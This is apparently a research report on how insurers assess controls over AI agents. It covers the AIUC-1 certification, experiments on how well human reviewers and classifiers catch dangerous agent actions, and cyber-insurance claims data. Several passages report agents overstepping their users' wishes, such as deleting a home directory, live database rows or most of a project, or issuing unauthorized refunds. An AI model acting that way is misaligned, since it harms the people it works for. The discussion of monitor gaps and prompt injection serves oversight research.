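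Blank forms also don't show what applicants answer or what underwriters do next. Insurers may follow up with calls, visits, automated scans or audits, which could fill many of these gaps. Adriko and Nurse note that for small firms, the premium may not justify the expense, and the insurer may rely on the form alone. The retailer is probably in this group.

### The structure of AIUC-1

An underwriter who can't afford to inspect a firm could ask for a certificate from someone who has inspected it. The AIUC-1 standard is partly meant to serve this purpose. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a co-founder of AIUC describes a certificate and an insurance product as two ways to build confidence between companies that sell AI agents and their customers. He says effective standards must be precise enough for an auditor to check a company against them.

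In July 2026 AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and attached the text of the latest release of AIUC-1. That release has 51 requirements in force across six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Accountability has the most, fifteen. Under each requirement, AIUC lists core controls as things a firm "should" do and supplemental controls as things it "may" do. Some requirements are themselves optional.

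AIUC illustrates the standard with a case much like the retailer's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorized refund. The firm first shows how it has restricted the agent by providing the settings that control which tools the agent can use, the limits on the number or size of transactions, and records of the agent's tool calls (its uses of other software). A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. In the example, human approval is only an optional, supplemental control.

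Human review is also mostly optional elsewhere in the standard. Firms can choose whether to adopt the requirement to flag high-risk outputs for a person. A firm that adopts it should define what counts as high-risk and detect it automatically, but assigning reviewers and recording their decisions are listed only as things it "may" do. A requirement to give users ways to pause, stop or redirect the system is optional too. Under this text, a firm could certify an agent without anyone ever approving its individual actions.

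A good argument for this choice is that a transaction limit works as well on the three-hundredth refund as on the first. A daily cap on total refunds might have reduced the retailer's $140,000 loss, which the clerk did nothing to prevent. But an insurer that requires human approval as a condition of cover can't treat the certificate as proof that the firm has that control.

### What an auditor accepts as evidence of a log

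Logging is a core requirement in AIUC-1. AIUC says firms should record inputs, processing steps and outputs in enough detail to support investigations, and store the records with access controls and "appropriate" retention periods. Two safeguards that would matter in a disputed claim are supplemental: a full record of the agent's chain of actions, including human approvals, and protection against altering or deleting entries.

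myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a third-party copy of an earlier version of this requirement, lists the typical evidence. For the log itself, an auditor would accept a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or some sample entries. For storage, the evidence is a screenshot that shows the retention period, the rules for removing sensitive data and the list of people who can view the log. The firm has to provide it every twelve months.

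The retailer could pass this check, because its log exists and a screenshot would show who can open it. None of the listed evidence would show that nobody has opened it. The screenshot would also show that entries expire after thirty days, and the auditor would have to decide whether this is "appropriate". Thirty days was too short to keep a full record of the refund fraud, which lasted six weeks.

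AIUC-1 does include some active monitoring. Under the standard, firms should set up alerts for agent actions that exceed security boundaries and watch tool calls for attempts at unauthorized access. These alerts would probably not have gone off in the refund case, because the agent was allowed to pay refunds and a clerk had approved the large ones. Regularly sampling the agent's outputs would have been more likely to expose the pattern, but the requirement that includes sampling is optional.

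Draft AI requirements from HITRUST, a US organization that certifies information security, have a similar gap for human review. The system's design must let operators evaluate the AI's outputs before relying on them and intervene in actions such as sending emails. The retailer's approval screen meets at least the second part, since the clerk can refuse any refund above $200, though she never does. On logs, the draft is more specific than AIUC-1. It lists what each record must contain, including the exact output and the model version, but leaves retention to the organization's own policy.

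The table shows what the evidence for AIUC-1 can establish. The entry for human approval is inferred from the kinds of evidence that Aguardic, a software vendor, lists for the standard's technical controls.

| Control | Evidence accepted | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval (supplemental) | Probably settings, code screenshots or logs | The agent asks a person before certain actions | Whether the person reads the request and stops bad ones |
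| Limits on tools and transactions (core) | Settings and records of tool calls | The agent has restrictions | Whether a series of small actions can get around them |
| Activity log (core) | Screenshots of settings, or sample entries | The system records and stores the agent's actions | Whether anybody reads the log in time |
| Quarterly test of tool calls | Results from an outside tester | How the agent behaved under the attacks tried | Other attacks, later changes and the human reviewer |

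### What the quarterly tests add

AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its intended scope, false statements presented as fact, unsafe tool calls and any other risks specific to its customers. Schellman, an auditing firm that works with AIUC, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. A company cannot pass such tests with a policy document, and the results are far stronger evidence than anything in the cyber application forms because they come from watching the agent act.

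The tests would still not have exposed the clerk. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that firms test how effectively staff can pause or restrict an agent, and that case studies show whether controls operated effectively as well as how they were designed. AIUC-1 itself makes neither staff testing nor evidence of effective operation a core requirement for human approval.

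Three months is also a long time between tests when a firm can change its system in an afternoon. AIUC says a financial firm should reassess an agent after certain changes, including a new model, new instructions, new tools or a different approval threshold. If a firm raised its threshold from $200 to $2,000 the day after an audit, its certificate would remain valid even though the audit had covered the old threshold, unless the firm reported the change or the next test revealed it.

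### Who chooses the scope and the auditor

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which of its products to certify and which tools and data to include. A vendor could have only its most restricted agent audited and advertise the certificate alongside its other agents. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model versions and tools the audit covered.

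AIUC refers to a scoping method based on an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment, which should limit this freedom. It also accepts much of the objection, saying that a vendor's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled the system properly. If the retailer bought its refund agent from a certified vendor, the certificate might cover the agent as shipped, but the retailer would have set the $200 limit, left the complaint off the screen and determined the clerk's workload. Documentation that separates the vendor's duties from the customer's is a supplemental control in an optional requirement.

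The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser says competition for repeat business and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, a common type of audit report on a service company's controls. Woods cites the older Common Criteria scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which vendors shopped around for the evaluator who would give them "the easiest ride". AIUC-1 has some protection against this because AIUC runs the technical tests itself and reviews the audit before issuing a certificate, though a lenient auditor could still accept a weak screenshot as evidence.

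Zeltser also objects that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The July 2026 text supports his point about society, which has only two requirements, on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for catastrophic weapons. The core evidence for both is test results from the developer of the underlying model, which the applicant only has to collect. His point is weaker for safety, where three of the twelve requirements call for outside testing every quarter. Accountability, which he doesn't single out, relies more heavily on paperwork, including three written failure plans, an acceptable use policy and a record of where the firm processes data.

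### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to Zeltser, the critic Zack Korman has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Schellman says AIUC's team first helps the applicant fix gaps in its policies and technical controls, then runs the tests, after which the auditor does the full audit. AIUC is therefore testing agents that it has helped to prepare. Schellman, for its part, says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice.

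Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. Rating agencies lacked that incentive because they did not have to repay investors when bonds they had rated highly defaulted.

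The strength of this reply depends on the contracts. A company that sells policies on behalf of another insurer may earn a commission while the other insurer pays most of the claims. A bad certificate would then hurt it mainly through lost future business. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, the company that issued it bears none of the vendor's losses. Timing also matters, because certification fees arrive at once and a large claim may take years.

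Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that more than 100 security executives from Fortune 500 companies contributed to the standard. If their companies buy AI agents, they have reason to want a demanding test, though they don't decide who passes. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few certifiers could lead to widespread false confidence.

Reading AIUC-1 isn't enough to judge how serious these conflicts are, because much depends on how strictly AIUC and its auditors apply words like "appropriate". It would help to know how many applicants fail or lose their certificates, and whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified agents. An insurer with enough clients of both kinds could eventually make that comparison from its own claims.

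## How well people review what agents ask to do: experiments and usage data

An insurance application form records human approval as something a firm has or lacks, but losses depend on the share of dangerous actions that reviewers catch. Since 2025, researchers have measured this share, or something close to it, by having people supervise an agent that does something wrong. In the results, the share caught ranges from about one in seven to about three in five. These studies test oversight of AI agents directly, but the participants were programmers, paid testers and members of the public, not staff reviewing actions at insured firms.

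### Why a reviewer stops reading

The person who approves an agent's actions is often also the person who wants the work finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* how the same user pursues a goal through the agent, gives it permissions, judges its steps and tries to foresee what might go wrong. These roles can conflict. The retailer's clerk can approve a refund with one click and shorten the queue, but if she refuses it, she has to write to the customer and explain.

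Repetition then turns the click into a habit. A rested person can also stop checking closely after learning, correctly, that nearly every request is fine, even though the term "approval fatigue" suggests tiredness. A regular user of AI tools, interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A break would help with tiredness but would do little to change this habit, and both causes may operate at once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue.

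An approval prompt also shows people the agent's decision before they have formed their own view. Mitchell and colleagues name two relevant biases. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a decision they have already seen. A screen could ask the clerk what the customer should get before showing the agent's figure, but she would then be doing the work that the retailer bought the agent to do.

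Even an alert reviewer may lack the information to judge a request. Coding agents ask permission to run commands, and a command often doesn't reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The clerk has the same difficulty because the screen leaves out the complaint.

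Over months, the reviewer may lose the knowledge she needs. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails.

### A model of the tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts fatigue into a formula:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

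Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has received so far, and r(ℓ) is the chance that she stops the current one if it is dangerous. C is her capacity, the number of requests she can review before her attention starts to slip. Until she exceeds it, ℓ − C is zero or negative, so the inner "max" gives zero and r stays at 1. After that, each further request lowers r by the slope until r reaches its minimum, r_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous request among the first 25, but her chance of stopping one falls to 60% at the 45th request and to 20% from the 65th onward.

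Suppose the retailer's clerk behaves this way, and software ranks the day's 300 large refunds by how suspicious they look. The retailer can send her all of them or only the most suspicious. In this invented example, the top ten include half of the bad refunds and the top forty include 80%. The bad refunds arrive at random points in her queue.

| Refunds sent to the clerk in a day | Share of bad refunds that reach her | Her average catch rate | Share of bad refunds stopped |
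|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 40 | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| 300 | 100% | 32% | 32% |

If the retailer sends her every request, she sees all the bad refunds but stops fewer of them than she would if she saw only ten requests. Past a certain point, each extra request reduces the reviewer's attention by more than it improves coverage.

Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored the harder actions for risk, simple rules scored the rest, and the simulated reviewer received those above a threshold. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when she saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent her 72% and let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when she saw them all. The best policy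 also depends on what one assumes about the reviewer. When Turan left her mistakes out of the calculation and counted a missed catastrophe as fifty times worse than a needless interruption, the best policy was to send her almost everything.

None of this is evidence about real people. Turan assumed the shape of the curve and says the result follows directly from it. The formula starts with a perfect reviewer and gives her no way to recover, even after a break. He also decided by himself which of the 125 actions were dangerous. The model does show that, under a plausible assumption, more approvals can fail to bring more safety, and that an insurer would need to know how well real reviewers perform at the start and how quickly they decline.

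### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic, the AI company that sells the coding agent Claude Code, published by far the largest of these experiments in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most approval prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the actions the agent proposes.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

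The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone caught 800 commands and the testers alone caught 6. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
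|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a firm already has the classifier, adding the person means it stops 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. The gain is 76 points when the firm starts with the person and adds the classifier.

People refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had noticed these as often as they noticed dangerous commands in general. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently more likely to get past people too. An underwriter who treated the two as independent and multiplied their miss rates would expect 9.5% of dangerous commands to get past both, but 10.4% did. The difference is small here, but it would grow with a better human reviewer whose mistakes overlapped with the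 classifier's in the same way.

There are good reasons to doubt that the catch rate in a typical workplace is 13.6%. Anthropic sponsored the study, sells the classifier and benefits when customers let its agent work for longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so some may have read a command that would wipe a disposable test machine and reasonably let it pass. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, but having nothing to lose seems likely to have mattered more. A developer looking after her employer's customer database would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the study did not measure how much more.

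The 89% figure also means little without the rate of false alarms, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, gives that rate as 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not agreed to let it delete the work's history. Anthropic warns that the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

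In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests will not produce safe behavior, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

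Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, those who reached the fiftieth may have been careless from the start.

The share of dangerous actions that reviewers catch at the start of a session matters more than how much it falls as they tire. Turan's reviewer still stops 20% of dangerous actions when she is most exhausted, which is better than Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. If real reviewers resemble these testers, shorter shifts would help them catch at most a few more dangerous actions in every hundred, since they would miss most of them even when fresh.

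### When people did better

People blocked more in an online experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In August 2026, 113 US residents with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven, while allowing 94.1% of the necessary actions.

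Several features of the experiment made reviewing requests easier than it is in real work. The experiment took about eleven minutes, so nobody had time to form a habit. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. Participants should have refused 39% of the requests, while the retailer's clerk might need to refuse one or two in a hundred. However, some of the unrequested actions were harmless enough that approving them was hardly a mistake. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call raises the share of unrequested actions blocked to 68%.

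The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often, and Yan's second group provides a rough test of this. A model handled eight necessary actions by itself and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions, which participants should have refused. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the people who were asked about every action. Filtering out harmless requests did not by itself make people more careful with the rest, though the difference between the groups may be chance, and with only 18 actions neither group had much opportunity to tire.

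A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. The group's overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action separately. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison. The pattern is still relevant to insurance forms, because a firm whose policy is to "ask a person" for every risky category has postponed all its decisions until the prompts appear.

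Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, including the group that let the most through.

### Confidence, warnings and skill

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap between people's confidence and their performance. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Unlike people approving single actions, the participants reviewed finished work and had time to test it. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

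A reviewer may therefore mistakenly believe that she reviews the agent's work carefully and sign a statement saying so. Her employer's attestation would be based on that belief.

Participants' behavior was a better sign of whether they had dealt with the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, probably because they were reading and thinking. A record of clicks and keystrokes could therefore make the less careful reviewer look busier.

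When the hidden defect came just after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If attention does fade that fast, a fraud that the whole support team hears about on Monday may have little effect on their approvals by Wednesday.

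The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though some of the rise may be due to practice. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A form that asks whether a person approves the agent's actions doesn't distinguish novices from experts.

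Supervision can also protect people who never notice the danger. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each completed eight web tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Every site contained a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when working alone in ten of the sixteen tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which helped them avoid the dark pattern even if they had not recognized it.

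The agent may account for much of this success. In separate tests, Operator avoided eleven of the dark patterns without help and stopped to ask its user about the other five. In those five tasks, supervisors avoided the dark pattern between 25% and 82% of the time. They did better than people working alone in four of the five, but in three of them at least half of the supervisors failed to avoid it.

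### What users do with approval prompts

Outside experiments, the best figures on approvals again come from Anthropic. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August 2026 article, and the earlier post gave 93%. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for whole tasks. A plan concerns what the user is trying to achieve, rather than one technical step as a permission prompt does.

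Approving individual actions is only part of how people supervise agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A developer who rejects bad plans and checks the finished code may protect her firm well even if she approves every prompt in between without reading it.

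Many users have turned off at least some approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules are narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users have in effect switched off approval for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions also begin in a mode that skips permission checks.

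A firm could therefore buy an agent that asks for approval by default and accurately describe that default on its insurance application, even though its developers turned the prompts off months ago. In the terms used for the retailer, the control would be declared but absent. Administrators can impose one setting on the whole organization, so an underwriter would learn more by asking whether the firm does this than whether the product has an approval feature.

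Anthropic also had a model grade the severity of any harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

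These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference could come from the flagging. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 150 other manual sessions and 400 other classifier sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for the classifier, even though the two modes are equally safe. Classifier sessions might be flagged more often because they tend to run longer without interruption, for example. Users also choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The figures are compatible with the classifier being safer but don't establish that it is.

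### Damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that misused their access to files. Confirmed harm is described in 158 of the reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a weakness not yet shown to have caused harm in 83. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory. Among the reports of harm or attacks that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

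The researchers counted problems with user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 public reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so nobody reviewed them. In 31, including six of those 80, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. These cases look different from Anthropic's experiment, where testers saw a clearly dangerous command and most approved it.

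Automatic approval is partly a result of too many prompts. Zhong and colleagues say users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of requests per session. Rigid protections can also lead users to accept risk. One user switched off a safeguard against deletion so that the agent could clear some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Public reports can't measure how often any of this happens. People write them when they notice damage and are angry or public-spirited enough to describe it. A user who approved a bad command may prefer to keep quiet, so the count of 105 could understate careless approvals.

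To reduce the need for prompts, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user reviews them together at the end. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden damage. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The designers ran this evaluation themselves. No file system can take back a password that an agent has already leaked, so theirs still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. But for damage that can be undone, a delay protects a firm even when nobody was paying attention at the time. The retailer could get a similar benefit by holding each refund for a day before paying it.

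### What an approval rate leaves out

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those and approve the other 99%, a higher rate than the users'.

Suppose two reviewers each see the same 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and each refuses 300. The first refuses all 100 dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones, perhaps because she wanted the job done differently. The second refuses 300 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of 0%.

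In general, if d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f

When d is 1%, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. A small change in f, which has nothing to do with safety, can hide the whole effect. The comparison between permission prompts and plans has the same weakness. Users may reject 39% of plans because they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, or because they dislike far more of them.

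The retailer's clerk approves everything. At 300 prompts a day, she approves 6,000 in twenty working days, and if 1% of those refunds are bad, she has let 60 through. Her 100% approval rate would look suspicious to an underwriter who knew that some requests were bad, but one who didn't know this couldn't tell whether she was careless or the customers were honest. A two-second response would show that she hadn't reviewed the request, since nobody can read and judge a complaint that quickly. A two-minute response would be weaker evidence that she had, because she might have spent the time on the phone. Measuring her catch rate requires knowing which requests were bad, so a planted test uses requests already known to be bad.

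### When a form credits only human approval

Suppose an insurer gives a premium credit to any firm where a person approves the agent's risky actions, and nothing for other forms of review. Three software firms each face 1,000 dangerous commands a year, and the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment apply to all three. The first firm relies on a person and stops 136 of the commands. The second relies on a classifier and stops 890. The third uses both and stops 896. The first and third firms get the credit. The second does not, although it lets through 110 dangerous commands and the first lets through 864. To qualify, the second firm would have to pay people to answer prompts all year, which would stop only six more commands.

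The real numbers would differ, and the vendor's figures probably overstate how well its product works. But the ranking of the first two firms would change only if people at work caught dangerous commands several times as often as the testers did, or if the classifier performed far worse than it did in the test.

A form like this can also make the review it rewards worse. If the credit requires a person to approve every action instead of only the riskiest few, the firm will send its reviewer more prompts, and nothing in the experiments suggests she will read them all.

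A vendor can also make a firm's insurance application inaccurate by changing a default setting. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans used the classifier by default, unless the customer had already chosen another setting. A small firm might have signed a statement in July that a person approves every command its coding agent runs. By September that statement could have become untrue without any decision by the firm, even though the change may have made the firm safer. If the firm then had a loss, its insurer would have grounds to dispute the application.

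Insurers have a reason to want people to review agents' requests. When thousands of policyholders rely on the same classifier, a command that gets past it at one firm will probably get past it at the others, and the insurer could face many claims at once. Human reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. A reviewer may also know something the classifier doesn't, such as whether a customer has made the same complaint about broken glass before, but she can use that knowledge only if the approval prompt includes the complaint and she has time to read it.

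Insurers could use the form to ask what share of bad actions the firm's reviewers, human or automated, stop and how the firm knows. The retailer has 300 approvals a day on record but could not answer either question.

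## Whether declared controls go with fewer losses: evidence from cyber insurance

An insurer with enough policies can divide its clients into those that declared a control and those that didn't, then see which group made more claims. Dedicated cover for AI agents is probably too new for this comparison, and when older policies cover losses caused by agents, insurers may not label them separately from ordinary cyber and professional liability claims.

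Cyber insurance is the nearest substitute for evidence from AI insurance. Its applicants also declare their controls on a form, and it has far more data. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, counts about 4.37 million policies and nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, or roughly one claim for every ninety policies.

Claims records alone don't show whether controls helped, because they leave out firms that had no claims. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), for example, sorts 10,402 claims by cause, such as phishing, malware and staff mistakes. A fair comparison also needs firms without claims, and a record of what each firm said about its controls.

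### Matching answers with claims

The broker Marsh has both kinds of record. Its clients fill in a self-assessment with hundreds of questions, and its parent company, Marsh McLennan, keeps a database of US cyber claims. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, analysts matched the answers with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted notices of circumstance, in which a client reports an event that caused no insured loss. They then gave each question a "signal strength":

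signal strength = share of "no" firms with a claim / share of "yes" firms with a claim

In an invented example, 1,000 firms say whether they train staff to spot fraudulent emails. Of the 800 that answer yes, 24 have a claim (3%). Of the 200 that answer no, 12 have a claim (6%). The signal strength is the second rate divided by the first, or 2. A value of 1 would mean that the answer didn't help predict claims, and a value below 1 would mean that firms that answered yes had claims more often.

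Marsh McLennan updated the study in August 2025 with data from thousands of organizations. The update uses the same ratio for breach claims, according to *No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells login software.

The highest score in 2023, 5.58, went to a question about hardening, which means replacing the weak settings that computers and software often come with. The question was whether the firm's software enforces and reapplies secure settings. Managing administrator rights on staff computers came second, at 2.92.

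The 5.58 ratio is imprecise because probably no more than forty firms answered no. Nearly all firms (96%) answered yes, and a Marsh web page describes the data as hundreds of responses. Suppose there were 13 claims among 480 firms that answered yes and three among 20 that answered no. The ratio would be about 5.5, but one claim fewer among the 20 would lower it to 3.7, and one more would raise it to 7.4.

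Slides by Scott Stransky, who heads Marsh McLennan's cyber research center, compare incident rates for organizations that do and don't appear in criminal marketplaces on the dark web. The rate was 8.69% among the 2,992 that did and 3.61% among the 14,945 that didn't. The ratio of about 2.4 is steadier than one from smaller groups because it rests on hundreds of incidents, and it doesn't depend on what anyone wrote on a form.

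### Multi-factor authentication on some systems or all of them

The 2023 study asked three questions about where a firm requires multi-factor authentication.

| Where the firm requires MFA | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| All remote logins | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical or sensitive data | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

Marsh McLennan treats a value below 1 as no discernible effect. Taken literally, the 0.85 for MFA on administrator accounts means that firms with it were about 18% more likely to have a claim than firms without it. Requiring a second proof of identity is unlikely to cause break-ins, so the cause must be chance or some other difference between the firms. Either could also have raised the scores of other controls.

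Firms that answered yes to all three questions were less likely to have a claim. If 5% of the comparison firms had a claim, about 3.5% of the firms that answered yes would. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps a lot only when a firm uses it broadly.

That may be right, but an invented example shows how the same pattern could arise for another reason. Suppose 400 firms use MFA everywhere, and 2% of them have a claim. Another 200 use it only for administrators, and 5% have a claim. The last 200 don't use it at all, but they are small firms that attract few attackers, and 2.5% have a claim. The question about administrators scores 0.83, because the firms with partial MFA raise the claim rate among firms that answered yes. Using MFA everywhere scores 1.9 against the other 400 firms combined. The firms with partial MFA may do badly because attackers use the gaps, or because they are larger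 and attract more attacks, and the scores alone don't show which.

Stransky told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies use MFA on only some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA", which is checkbox compliance. The retailer's $200 threshold leaves a similar gap.

By 2025, asking whether a firm had MFA was nearly useless for telling applicants apart. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) gives adoption rates of 90% to 100%. Suppose 98% of applicants have MFA, 4% of all applicants will have a claim, and 12% of those without MFA will have one. An applicant with MFA then has a 3.8% chance of a claim. That is less than a third of the rate for firms without MFA, but a truthful "yes" lowers the insurer's estimate only from 4% to 3.8%.

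Questions about a control's quality and coverage can still separate applicants. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), a summary of the updated study, links phishing-resistant MFA to a 9% lower chance of a breach than other MFA. It also reports on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which looks for attacks on individual computers. Each additional quarter of a firm's computers with EDR went with a further 10% reduction in the chance of a breach. If these reductions compound, a firm with EDR on every computer has about a 27% lower chance of a breach than one with EDR on a quarter of them, though both could truthfully say they use it.

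These differences are modest. If 40 of 1,000 firms with ordinary MFA have a breach claim in a year, a 9% reduction leaves about 36.

### What eighteen studies have in common

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) compared Marsh McLennan's 2023 results with those of 17 other studies. Eleven of the 18 came from industry and seven from universities. All linked security measures at real organizations to outcomes such as insurance claims, infected devices or the cost of a breach. The researchers extracted 128 results and compared rankings, because the studies defined and measured controls too differently for their effect sizes to be comparable.

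Reducing the attack surface, the part of a firm's systems that an attacker can reach, was the strongest measure. It includes hardening and closing unused network connections. Fast patching (installing security updates promptly) came second. Both require ongoing work by system administrators, and Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

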